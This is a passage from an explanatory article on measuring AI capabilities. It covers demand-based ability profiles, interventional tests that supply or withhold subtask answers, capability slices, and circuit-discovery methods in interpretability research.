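Researchers can use the ratings to examine a benchmark before testing any model on it. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items have an average level of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of levels. They call it specific if its average is below 2 on the scale for every ability its creators don't claim it measures. None of the 20 benchmarks met both standards. Fourteen were sensitive to at least one ability, but according to the ADeLe Team's summary, nine of these were not sensitive to any ability their creators claimed they measured.

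For example, a benchmark of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it met the sensitivity standard only on the scales for knowledge of applied science and of social science. An agency that chose this benchmark to find out whether a model can apply eligibility rules would learn less about the model's logical reasoning than it expected. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, though. A benchmark made up entirely of level-4 logic problems would fail for lack of spread, but it could be good for comparing models whose ability is near that level.

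Profiles can also explain why benchmarks with similar labels give very different scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad problems), 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. The two OlymMATH versions have similar profiles, except that the hard one demands more quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. GPQA demands less reasoning than even the easy version, but much more knowledge of natural and applied science. It might be possible to say up to what level the model can reason, but these scores give no single answer to whether it can.

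### One item, from ratings to an ability level

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues give the ratings for a question about a 58-year-old man:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied science, which includes medicine |
| 4 | Natural science |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, volume |
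| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does and doesn't know |
| 0 | The other five scales |

A model could get this question wrong because it lacks the specialist knowledge, even if its logic is fine. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an item towards a scale only if none of its other ratings is higher. This question counts only towards applied science, at level 5. An easier question about population counts towards identifying relevant information at level 2, because its other ratings are all 1 or lower.

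The next step is to calculate the model's success rate at each level of a scale and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success at level *l*) = σ(*k* × (*a* − *l*))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Rosetta Stone equation, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability. When *l* equals *a*, the formula gives 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model should get about half of the level-4 items right. (Zhou and colleagues actually report the area under the curve, which is usually almost the same number and can't be negative.)

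For natural science, 3,785 items qualified: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, got 62% of them right, and its curve gives an ability of 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same and the fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items. This is an advantage over average accuracy, which depends on how many hard items the benchmark includes.

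The estimate still depends on the choice of items in another way. An item that counts towards natural science at level 4 can also be rated 4 for logic, so a model with good science and weak logic could get too low a science level. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between the demands in the battery affect their procedure and could make the curves less accurate. The ratings for learning and abstraction, for example, correlate above 0.8 with those for logical reasoning and for one of the metacognition scales.

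High ability scores also depend partly on an assumption. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, where the rubrics stop, so Zhou and colleagues had to extend the curves beyond their data by adding an imaginary point at level 20 with a success rate of zero. They gave this point half of the total weight in the fit. Any ability well above 5 is therefore an extrapolation. The strongest of the 15 models they tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have long since overtaken, and the battery has very few good items at level 5 or above. Profiling today's best models would require harder items and higher levels.

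Among the models tested, larger ones had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result is surprising, though it comes from only about 300 items.

### Predicting success on new items

The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. The question about the 58-year-old man demands only levels 2 and 3, so the model is unlikely to fail because of its reasoning. It is more likely to fail on applied science, which the question demands at level 5, especially as small models tended to have weaker knowledge. This comparison suggests where the model might fail, but it doesn't give the probability that it will.

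Zhou and colleagues train an *assessor*, a separate program that predicts whether a particular model will answer an item correctly. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first check whether an item's applied-science rating is above 3, then whether its volume is above 2, continuing until it places the item in a group of past items with a known success rate. The assessor takes the 18 ratings and the unguessability value and returns a probability of success. It doesn't use the ability profile or run the model on the new item.

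There are two measures of how good the predictions are. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with one that used averaged word vectors and one made by fine-tuning a language model on the questions' text. These are their averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

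| Assessor's input | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| Word vectors | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Question text (fine-tuned model) | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 |

On new items from familiar tasks, the demand ratings sorted items as well as the fine-tuned model did and gave better-calibrated probabilities. Their performance also dropped less on tasks missing from the training data. When Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, the AUROC for demand ratings fell to 0.75 and the calibration error rose to 0.04, while the other two assessors got worse by more. A model's average accuracy, the usual basis for such predictions, has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every item the same probability.

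With an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor ranks the failure above the success in a quarter of the pairs that contain one of each. The decline on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the battery covers. Both problems could be fixed, but for now the method predicts least reliably for reasoning models, which are the kind people use most.

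Some of the predictive power comes from inputs other than abilities. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability (how unfamiliar, long and hard to guess an item is) made "fairly good" predictions. An assessor with six of the 19 inputs lost only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC on average. Five of the six were abilities or knowledge, including logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and the sixth was unguessability.

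The assessor would also typically miss the effect of wording in the logic problems described earlier, where rephrasing a rule could flip a model's answer. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently, so the assessor would give both nearly the same probability. It might be right about how often the model fails on rules of that kind, but the agency couldn't use it to predict which wording will cause the failure.

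### Three other ways to choose the abilities

Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from earlier work that combined human psychology, animal cognition research, and AI. Other researchers have drawn up quite different lists.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. Psychologists developed the theory from decades of factor analyses of people's test scores. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills below those. The paper uses ten broad abilities to measure how close an AI system is to a well-educated adult. Each ability is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage. This total is simple, but very different models can get the same one, because a model can lose 10 points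 either by being unable to store any new memories or by falling slightly short in every ability.

Researchers at Google DeepMind avoid a single total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models as well as psychological tests. Their list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They propose to score a system in three stages:

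1. Test it on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no model can train on them. An independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

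A percentile is easy to understand, and the human population changes much more slowly than the population of AI models. But a percentile doesn't tell a user which tasks a system can do. A system could outperform 90% of people at a kind of reasoning that hardly anyone does well. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with three made-up systems, and say good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The ADeLe Team argues that frameworks like this can't explain or predict much because they have no general scales of demand. That may be true, but there are no results yet to test it on.

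The most detailed list is in Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, which sets out 91 subskills in 14 domains and arranges the domains in three layers:

- *Primitive*: perception, attention and memory.
- *Constructed*: reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others think), and two kinds of language ability, one for literal meaning and one for meaning in context.
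- *Integrative*: planning, metacognition, creativity, social interaction, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

Fang and colleagues started from psychology textbooks, then had ten research assistants search 50 years of literature to refine the definitions. They placed a domain in a higher layer if children develop it later or if it relies on abilities in the layers below. When the two criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to reliance on lower layers. Moral reasoning, for instance, relies on theory of mind when the judgment depends on what someone intended.

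If the layers held for AI models, an evaluator who saw a model fail at moral reasoning could look for the cause by checking theory of mind next, and then memory. But Fang and colleagues say they have not validated these dependencies. They used the list to classify 15,934 research papers on language models and did not score any models with it. About 22% of the papers dealt directly with the literal meaning of language and 21% with reasoning, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. Dividing the domains into subskills also added little to the classification, since in ten domains a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the domain's papers. The list of 91 subskills is useful for finding neglected topics, but so far there is no evidence that it would describe or predict a model's performance better than a shorter list.

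### Abilities that come apart in people

The main objection to all these lists is that they come from the study of humans. Psychologists treat memory and reasoning as separate partly because some people are good at one and poor at the other, and because brain injuries can damage only one of them. A language model has a different structure and learned in a different way, so its abilities may not divide along the same lines. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and that these systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

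The ADeLe profiles provide some evidence for the objection. Models trained to reason at length scored better on modelling minds as well as on logic, so the two abilities may be less separate in models than the list implies. Fang and colleagues describe the reverse problem, "ability inversion", in which models do well on advanced reasoning tests but still make mistakes in counting or simple symbol manipulation. In a person, difficulty with the basic skill would normally hold back the advanced one. If that isn't so for models, a hierarchy based on child development could lead an evaluator to look for the wrong cause.

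Zhou and colleagues reply that their scales describe tasks. They treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of the other, whether or not the two go together in people or in models. By this standard, the scales have to be understandable, explain successes and failures, and predict new ones, but they don't have to match anything inside a model. Fixing the list in advance also lets a scale become informative later. Zhou and colleagues say their reasoning scales might have revealed little about models before 2025 but became useful when reasoning models arrived.

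This is a good defence of rating items by what they demand, and the predictions on new tasks support it, but it is a weaker defence of these particular 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues report that two rival schemes predicted less well, but both were much coarser. One sorts tasks into six categories, such as summarising and retrieving information, and the other is Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals in six levels. Neither comparison shows that a different list of 18 scales would do worse. The ADeLe Team, discussing a competing set of scales from the OECD, says the initial choice matters little as long as researchers then test how well the scales explain and predict.

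Explanation is harder to test than prediction. Zhou and colleagues say that profiles allow causal explanations and answers to "what if" questions. They argue, for example, that if the DeepSeek model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would barely change, because a typical GSM8K item demands only 2, but that a fall to 1 would lower the score sharply. This inference from the profile is plausible, but they did not test it by reducing the model's ability. It may not be possible to lower quantitative reasoning without also lowering logic, and demand ratings can't show whether it is, because they describe only the items.

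Changing the item is easier, as in the idea of describing each film in the prompt. If a model fails the question about the 58-year-old man because it lacks medical knowledge, adding the relevant facts to the question should help, and adding a hint about the logic should not. If both helped equally, that would cast doubt on the explanation, even if the ratings had predicted the failure well.

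## Controlled experiments that separate the steps of a task

An evaluator can run a small controlled experiment by adding medical facts to a question and checking whether the model then gets it right. The evaluator changes one thing the item requires and keeps the rest the same, so there are fewer possible explanations for any change in success. With enough items, evaluators can use experiments like this to isolate units much smaller than "reasoning" or "coding" without looking inside the model.

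### Matched pairs

The simplest design is a matched pair of items, such as the sentences "The letters on the desk are old" and "The letters on the desk is old". The sentences differ in one word, and the evaluator checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen brought this method to the systematic testing of language models in 2018, and the 2020 benchmark BLiMP extended it to 67,000 pairs. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, uses pairs because models can often label single sentences correctly from superficial cues. A good pair makes such a cue misleading. In the example above, the noun nearest the verb, "desk", is singular, so a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong sentence.

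The agency with its eligibility rules could run a similar experiment. Version A of an application gives the household's income as 1,840 euros, and version B lists three payments that add up to 1,840 euros. The rules and the right decision are the same. A single pair would show very little, because models sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose the model decides 92 out of 100 applications correctly in version A and 70 in version B. The change from A to B evidently makes it fail more often, but this doesn't show that the model can't add. Version B also contains more numbers, and the model may have compared the wrong one with the income limit. A version C with both the payments and the total would help. If the model again decided 92 correctly, the extra numbers alone would not be the problem.

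Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, used this approach on puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. They suspected that models were misreading the images in these puzzles, where many people attribute low scores to poor reasoning. They had a model describe each image in words, one image at a time so that no description could reveal what the images had in common. Then they gave the model the puzzle again with the descriptions added.

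GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC. On another set, the success rate of LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. These models are old, so the method is more interesting than the scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception, because they think the descriptions don't make the reasoning easier. This assumption that describing and reasoning are completely separate is too strong, since a model that mentions "a red square in the corner" in its description has already picked out an object that may matter to the rule.

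They also read the models' reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. With descriptions, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. On some puzzles where the models used to fail at perception, they now got past that step and failed at a later one, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean they had become worse at reasoning. Counting first errors therefore can't show how well a model would do the later steps if the earlier ones went right.

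### Supplying, corrupting or withholding a step

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, measure this directly for multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. They break each task into *unit tasks* and draw a graph of which ones depend on which. One of their tasks is to find the total shown by the dice in a picture:

- X₁: how many dice are there?
- X₂: which face of each die is on top?
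- X₃: how many dots are on that face? This depends on X₂.
- Y: what is the total? This depends on X₁, X₂ and X₃.

A step's *prerequisites*, or parents, are the unit tasks it depends on directly. The step's outcome is Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ), where Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents' outcomes and Nᵢ for everything else that affects the result, including chance.

The evaluator can put each prerequisite in one of three states. In state 1, the prompt includes the sub-question with its correct answer, and where the answer is a location, a box or path also marks it on the image. In state 0, the prompt includes the sub-question with a plausible wrong answer. In state ∅, the prompt contains nothing about it. A model's success rate on a step, with all of that step's prerequisites in the same state, gives three measures:

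- **Natural capability (NC)** is the success rate with nothing supplied.
- **Intrinsic capability (IC)** is the success rate with correct answers supplied.
- **Resilience capability (RC)** is the success rate with wrong answers supplied.

Suppose two models each get 30 out of 100 dice totals right unaided, so both have an NC of 0.30. Given the correct answers to X₁, X₂ and X₃, model A gets 90 right, for an IC of 0.90, and model B gets 40, for an IC of 0.40. Supplying the prerequisites removes 60 of model A's 70 errors, so most of its failures were *cascading errors*, which began in an earlier step. Model B usually gets the total wrong even when given the number of dots on every die. Although their ordinary scores are the same, a developer should work on model A's vision and model B's arithmetic.

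Two further measures show which prerequisite matters most. The S-Score estimates the share of an unaided model's failures that are corrected by supplying one prerequisite. If the dot counts alone raise model A's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.86, their S-Score is (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.80. The N-Score starts with every prerequisite supplied and estimates the share of successes lost when one is withheld. If model A's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.36 without the dot counts, their N-Score is (0.90 − 0.36) / 0.90 = 0.60. Hu and colleagues set negative values to zero and prove that the scores are lower bounds. Supplying a prerequisite may make some right answers wrong, in which case it must have corrected more failures than the net change suggests.

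### What the experiment found

CADET, the benchmark built on this method, has ten tasks, 46 unit tasks and 1,144 instances. The tasks range from dice and mazes to working out the cause of an event in traffic. Human raters wrote and checked the questions, and dropped 22% of the candidate instances because of problems such as a car too small to identify in one of the views. The results therefore apply to scenes somewhat clearer than those a camera would normally record.

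Hu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Gemini models. These are the averages over the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites:

| Category | NC | IC | RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Cognitive steps, such as counting, arithmetic and finding causes, had the lowest natural score but the second-highest intrinsic score. Supplying correct prerequisites removed 54% of the errors on these steps, compared with 25% to 28% of the errors on spatial and temporal steps. Someone who saw only the natural scores would have mistaken reasoning for the weakest area.

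Separating the steps also reveals differences between models. On temporal steps, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 have almost identical natural scores, 0.407 and 0.409. With correct prerequisites, Qwen scores 0.480 and Kimi scores 0.586, so more of Kimi's failures evidently start in earlier steps.

The ranking of categories is less reliable, because some tasks leave more work than others once the model has the answers to earlier steps. A model that is given the number of dots on each die only has to add them, so a high IC on that task is not evidence of strong reasoning in general. In the maze task, the answer to any earlier step would have revealed the final answer, so Hu and colleagues showed the path so far instead.

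A few prerequisites accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Supplying only the one with the highest S-Score achieved 84% of the gain from supplying them all. This prerequisite was often not the one the model did worst on when each was tested separately. In a task that asks the model to put several camera views in order of time, working out the viewpoint was not the least accurate step, but supplying it alone raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65. An evaluator who tested the sub-questions separately and fixed the weakest would have missed it. However, finding the prerequisite that matters most takes 12 runs per item, instead of one, for a task with five prerequisites.

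Wrong answers usually did more harm than missing ones. In a task about counting musical notes, withholding one perceptual fact while supplying the others eliminated 4% to 16% of successes, whereas replacing it with a wrong one eliminated 27% to 73%. This matters for any system that passes extracted facts from one step to the next. On cognitive steps, however, 10 of the 12 models did slightly better with wrong prerequisites than with none, so the prompt may supply something useful besides the false fact.

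### A hint changes more than one thing

A likely explanation is that a list of sub-questions helps a model organise its work, even if the answers are wrong. Hu and colleagues checked this on two models by supplying the sub-questions without answers, and the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Adding the correct answers as text raised it to 0.71, and marking locations on the images raised it to 0.74. The answers therefore account for most of the gain, but roughly a quarter of it (0.05 out of 0.21) appears without them. This part of IC − NC is not evidence that the model got a prerequisite wrong.

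The wrong answers may also contain useful information. Hu and colleagues drew wrong numbers from near the right one, for instance within two of a true value of 5, so that they would be plausible. A model could therefore use a wrong number as a rough guide without treating it as correct. For these reasons, RC is better understood as performance with a particular kind of bad hint than as resistance to the model's own mistakes.

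### Capability slices

Running such interventions on every item is expensive. A cheaper approach is to label existing benchmark items by what they require and look for groups on which the model keeps failing. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, call such a group a *capability slice*. Its items share four kinds of label:

- *Background condition*: the information available, such as a whole passage or only the question.
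- *Task type*: what the item asks for, such as a fact or a piece of code.
- *Solving operation*: what the model must do to get the answer, such as counting or combining evidence.
- *Output constraint*: the form of the answer and how the scorer judges it.

Most of these labels record what kind of requirement an item has, whereas the demand levels in ADeLe record how much of an ability it needs. Two language models labelled the items independently, and people settled the disagreements.

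Li and colleagues don't diagnose a weakness from one failed item, because the cause may be an unlucky answer, ambiguous wording or a scoring problem. They call a slice weak only if the model fails consistently on items with similar requirements. A low score on a whole benchmark isn't enough either, since the benchmark may mix several slices. When they rank combinations of mathematical operations by weakness, they multiply each one's score by log(1 + *n*) × √(*n* / (*n* + 50)), where *n* is the number of items. A combination with four items therefore gets about one-fifteenth of the weight of one with 1,000. They also discard three-operation combinations with fewer than 30 items. These precautions are sensible because accuracy on a small slice is unstable. In one of their later comparisons, a single changed answer moved the accuracy on a four-item slice by 25 points.

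The fourth label helped explain why a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.3% to 25.1% after further training. The model could still do the tasks but failed to stop after answering. Its score fell sharply even on multiple-choice items, where it only had to name an option. Among the extracted answers that Li and colleagues audited, 69% began with the correct answer, up from 50% before the training, but the model often kept writing and the scorer rejected the result. The training had never rewarded the model for predicting the marker that ends a text. When they repeated the training with only this changed, the score rose to 66.4%, while the share of answers that began correctly stayed at 69%.

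Unlike that second training run, a slice by itself is not a controlled experiment. The model got 49% of items involving arithmetic right, but only about 24% of those that also required tracking several constraints. The second group may be harder in other ways too, for instance because more of its items come from a harder benchmark. Showing that the constraints were responsible would require matched items.

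Li and colleagues tested their diagnosis of the model's mathematical weaknesses by training it on more problems with the weak combinations of operations. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the model then solved 26.7% of problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 6.7% after the same amount of training without this targeting. On easier tests that allowed one attempt per problem, accuracy on the ten weakest pairs of operations rose by an average of only 0.16 points. The combinations were useful for choosing training data, but these results are weak evidence that each one is a separate capability.

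### What behaviour can't separate

In the dice example, the score depends heavily on the researcher's graph. If the researcher had left out X₃, the dot counts, and supplied only the number of dice and the top faces, Model A would have seemed bad at addition. It would have scored 0.36 instead of 0.90, the same as when the evaluator withheld the dot counts. The word "intrinsic" is therefore too strong, because errors on any prerequisite missing from the graph lower the score for the step being tested.

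Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are incomplete and don't describe a model's internal computation, but argue that the scores are still valid because each is a success rate measured under stated conditions. This is right, and it makes IC useful in practice for estimating how often the model would succeed if another system supplied these facts. IC is a weaker basis for saying that a model has or lacks "temporal reasoning". A model may also use a fact in its prompt differently from one it has worked out for itself.

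Even if the graph is perfect, two models might both reach an IC of 0.90 on the dice task, one by adding the numbers and the other by recalling common sums. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) calls this possibility by its usual name, multiple realizability. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), whether two models share a mechanism is a separate question with its own test.

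The same problem can arise within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on variants of a single task, such as working out which of two named people received something. For some pairs of variants, the circuit that explained the model's behaviour on each one failed to explain it on the other. An evaluator who carefully matched such items and averaged the results could still be averaging over two mechanisms.

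Additional behavioural tests can sometimes distinguish between mechanisms. The model that recalls common sums would probably fail on a picture with twenty dice, but the evaluator has to suspect recall before thinking of that test.

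## Circuits as units of capability

If one model adds the dots on the dice and another recalls common sums, their internal computations differ. Researchers who want to define units by such differences often look for circuits. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one node to another if the second can take the first's output from the residual stream as input. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for one behaviour. It would make a good unit of capability if the model used the same parts on every example of a task, and if removing them harmed performance on that task more than on others.

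### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. This task, indirect object identification (IOI), has a simple solution: list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Finding the circuit takes six steps, which most later studies share:

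1. Build a dataset that represents the task. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.
2. Choose a measure of success. They used the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56 (a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1), and the right name won in 99.3% of sentences.
3. Pair each clean input with a corrupted one that keeps its structure but lacks the information the task depends on. Here, the corrupted sentence has three different names, so no name appears twice and there is no right answer.
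4. Score each part of the model by how much the output changes when the part's activation comes from the corrupted input.
5. Keep the parts with the largest effects.
6. Test whether these parts are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

For the fourth step, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends directly to certain later parts. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those heads, and continued back towards the input. Three groups of heads do most of the work:

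- *Duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- *Name-mover heads* look back at the names and copy whichever one they attend to. With "John" suppressed, this is usually "Mary".

The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues also checked that the heads do what their names suggest. When they simulated a name-mover head attending only to one name, that name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

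### Sufficient and necessary

A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model is ablated. Researchers usually call this faithfulness and measure it as a fraction:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, comparing the circuit's logit difference directly with the full model's. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance.

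A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and the IOI circuit shows why this needs a separate test. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two performed alike after random removals, but a deliberate search found removals after which their scores differed by as much as 3.09, so the circuit was still missing something important. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so a high faithfulness score doesn't single out one correct circuit.

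Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks running throughout. The model can't do the task with every MLP block after the first switched off, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when combined with MLP blocks that aren't part of the circuit.

Even so, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a useful prediction: a model that finds the answer by detecting duplicates should have trouble when the right name is also duplicated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, though they used it to find them.

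### Attribution scores

Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching each one separately would take one run of the model per edge for every input. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. It runs the model on the clean and the corrupted input, then multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that activation.

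The estimate can fail badly where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose an activation is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's error stays at 0 until the activation drops below 2, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Patching in the corrupted value would raise the error by 2. But at the clean value of 4, a small change doesn't affect the error, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

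Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. Their method is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ

- z and z′ are the output of node u on the clean and the corrupted input.
- gₖ is the gradient of the error with respect to the input of node v, when the model runs on the k-th blend.
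- m is the number of blends, usually 5.

In the example, suppose the activation takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4 on the five blends. The gradient is −1 at the first two values and 0 at the others, so its average is −0.4. The score is (0 − 4) × (−0.4) = 1.6, which is close to the true effect of 2.

Hanna and colleagues then select edges by the absolute size of their scores, so that the circuit includes parts that hinder the behaviour. They remove any node that no longer connects the input to the output. They look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits based on each task's own measure were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. On verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on IOI, under the usual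 measure, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of only about 0.6, while circuits from full activation patching passed 0.8.

### A benchmark for the methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares such methods under the same conditions. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles described earlier. Every clean input has a fixed corrupted partner, and some of the test data is private. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects not found in the public ones, so a method can't do well on them just by fitting the examples it has seen.

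The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits with anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, so a method isn't judged by one circuit of a convenient size. One overall score rewards circuits that perform the task well. A second measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. The second score suits an evaluator who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

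EAP-IG did best on average. Its distance score for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. For the harder ARC questions in Llama 3.1 8B, its score was 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. The methods therefore find real structure in tasks that resemble ordinary benchmarks, but capture it less accurately than in IOI.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could check the methods' results against it. They measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Patching every edge individually scored only 0.28, even though EAP-IG approximates that method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had time to patch fewer examples, or because the effect of removing one edge poorly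 predicts the effect of removing many together.

The benchmark is a good test of whether a method finds a small set of parts that reproduces a behaviour, but it doesn't test whether those parts are specific to that behaviour.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, the colour questions, and the easy and hard halves of ARC. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They looked for circuits made of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for circuits made of individual neurons. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

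Most studies average the attribution scores over a dataset before selecting a circuit. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task, by taking the parts with the highest scores on that input. Their main results use the top 10%. They then formed a *consensus circuit* from the parts that appear in at least a given share P of these per-input circuits, usually half. Reuse measures how much of each per-input circuit the consensus circuit covers:

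Reuse@P = average over inputs i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here, Cᵢ is the circuit for input i, S is the consensus circuit, and |Cᵢ| is the number of parts in Cᵢ. Suppose a task has only three inputs, with these circuits:

| Input | Parts in its circuit | Share covered by the consensus circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 63 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| 12 + 35 | A, B, C, E | 3/4 |
| 28 + 51 | A, B, F, G | 2/4 |

A, B and C appear in at least half of the circuits, so they form the consensus circuit. Reuse is the average of 75%, 75% and 50%, or 67%. If a part had to appear in every circuit, only A and B would qualify, and reuse would be 50%.

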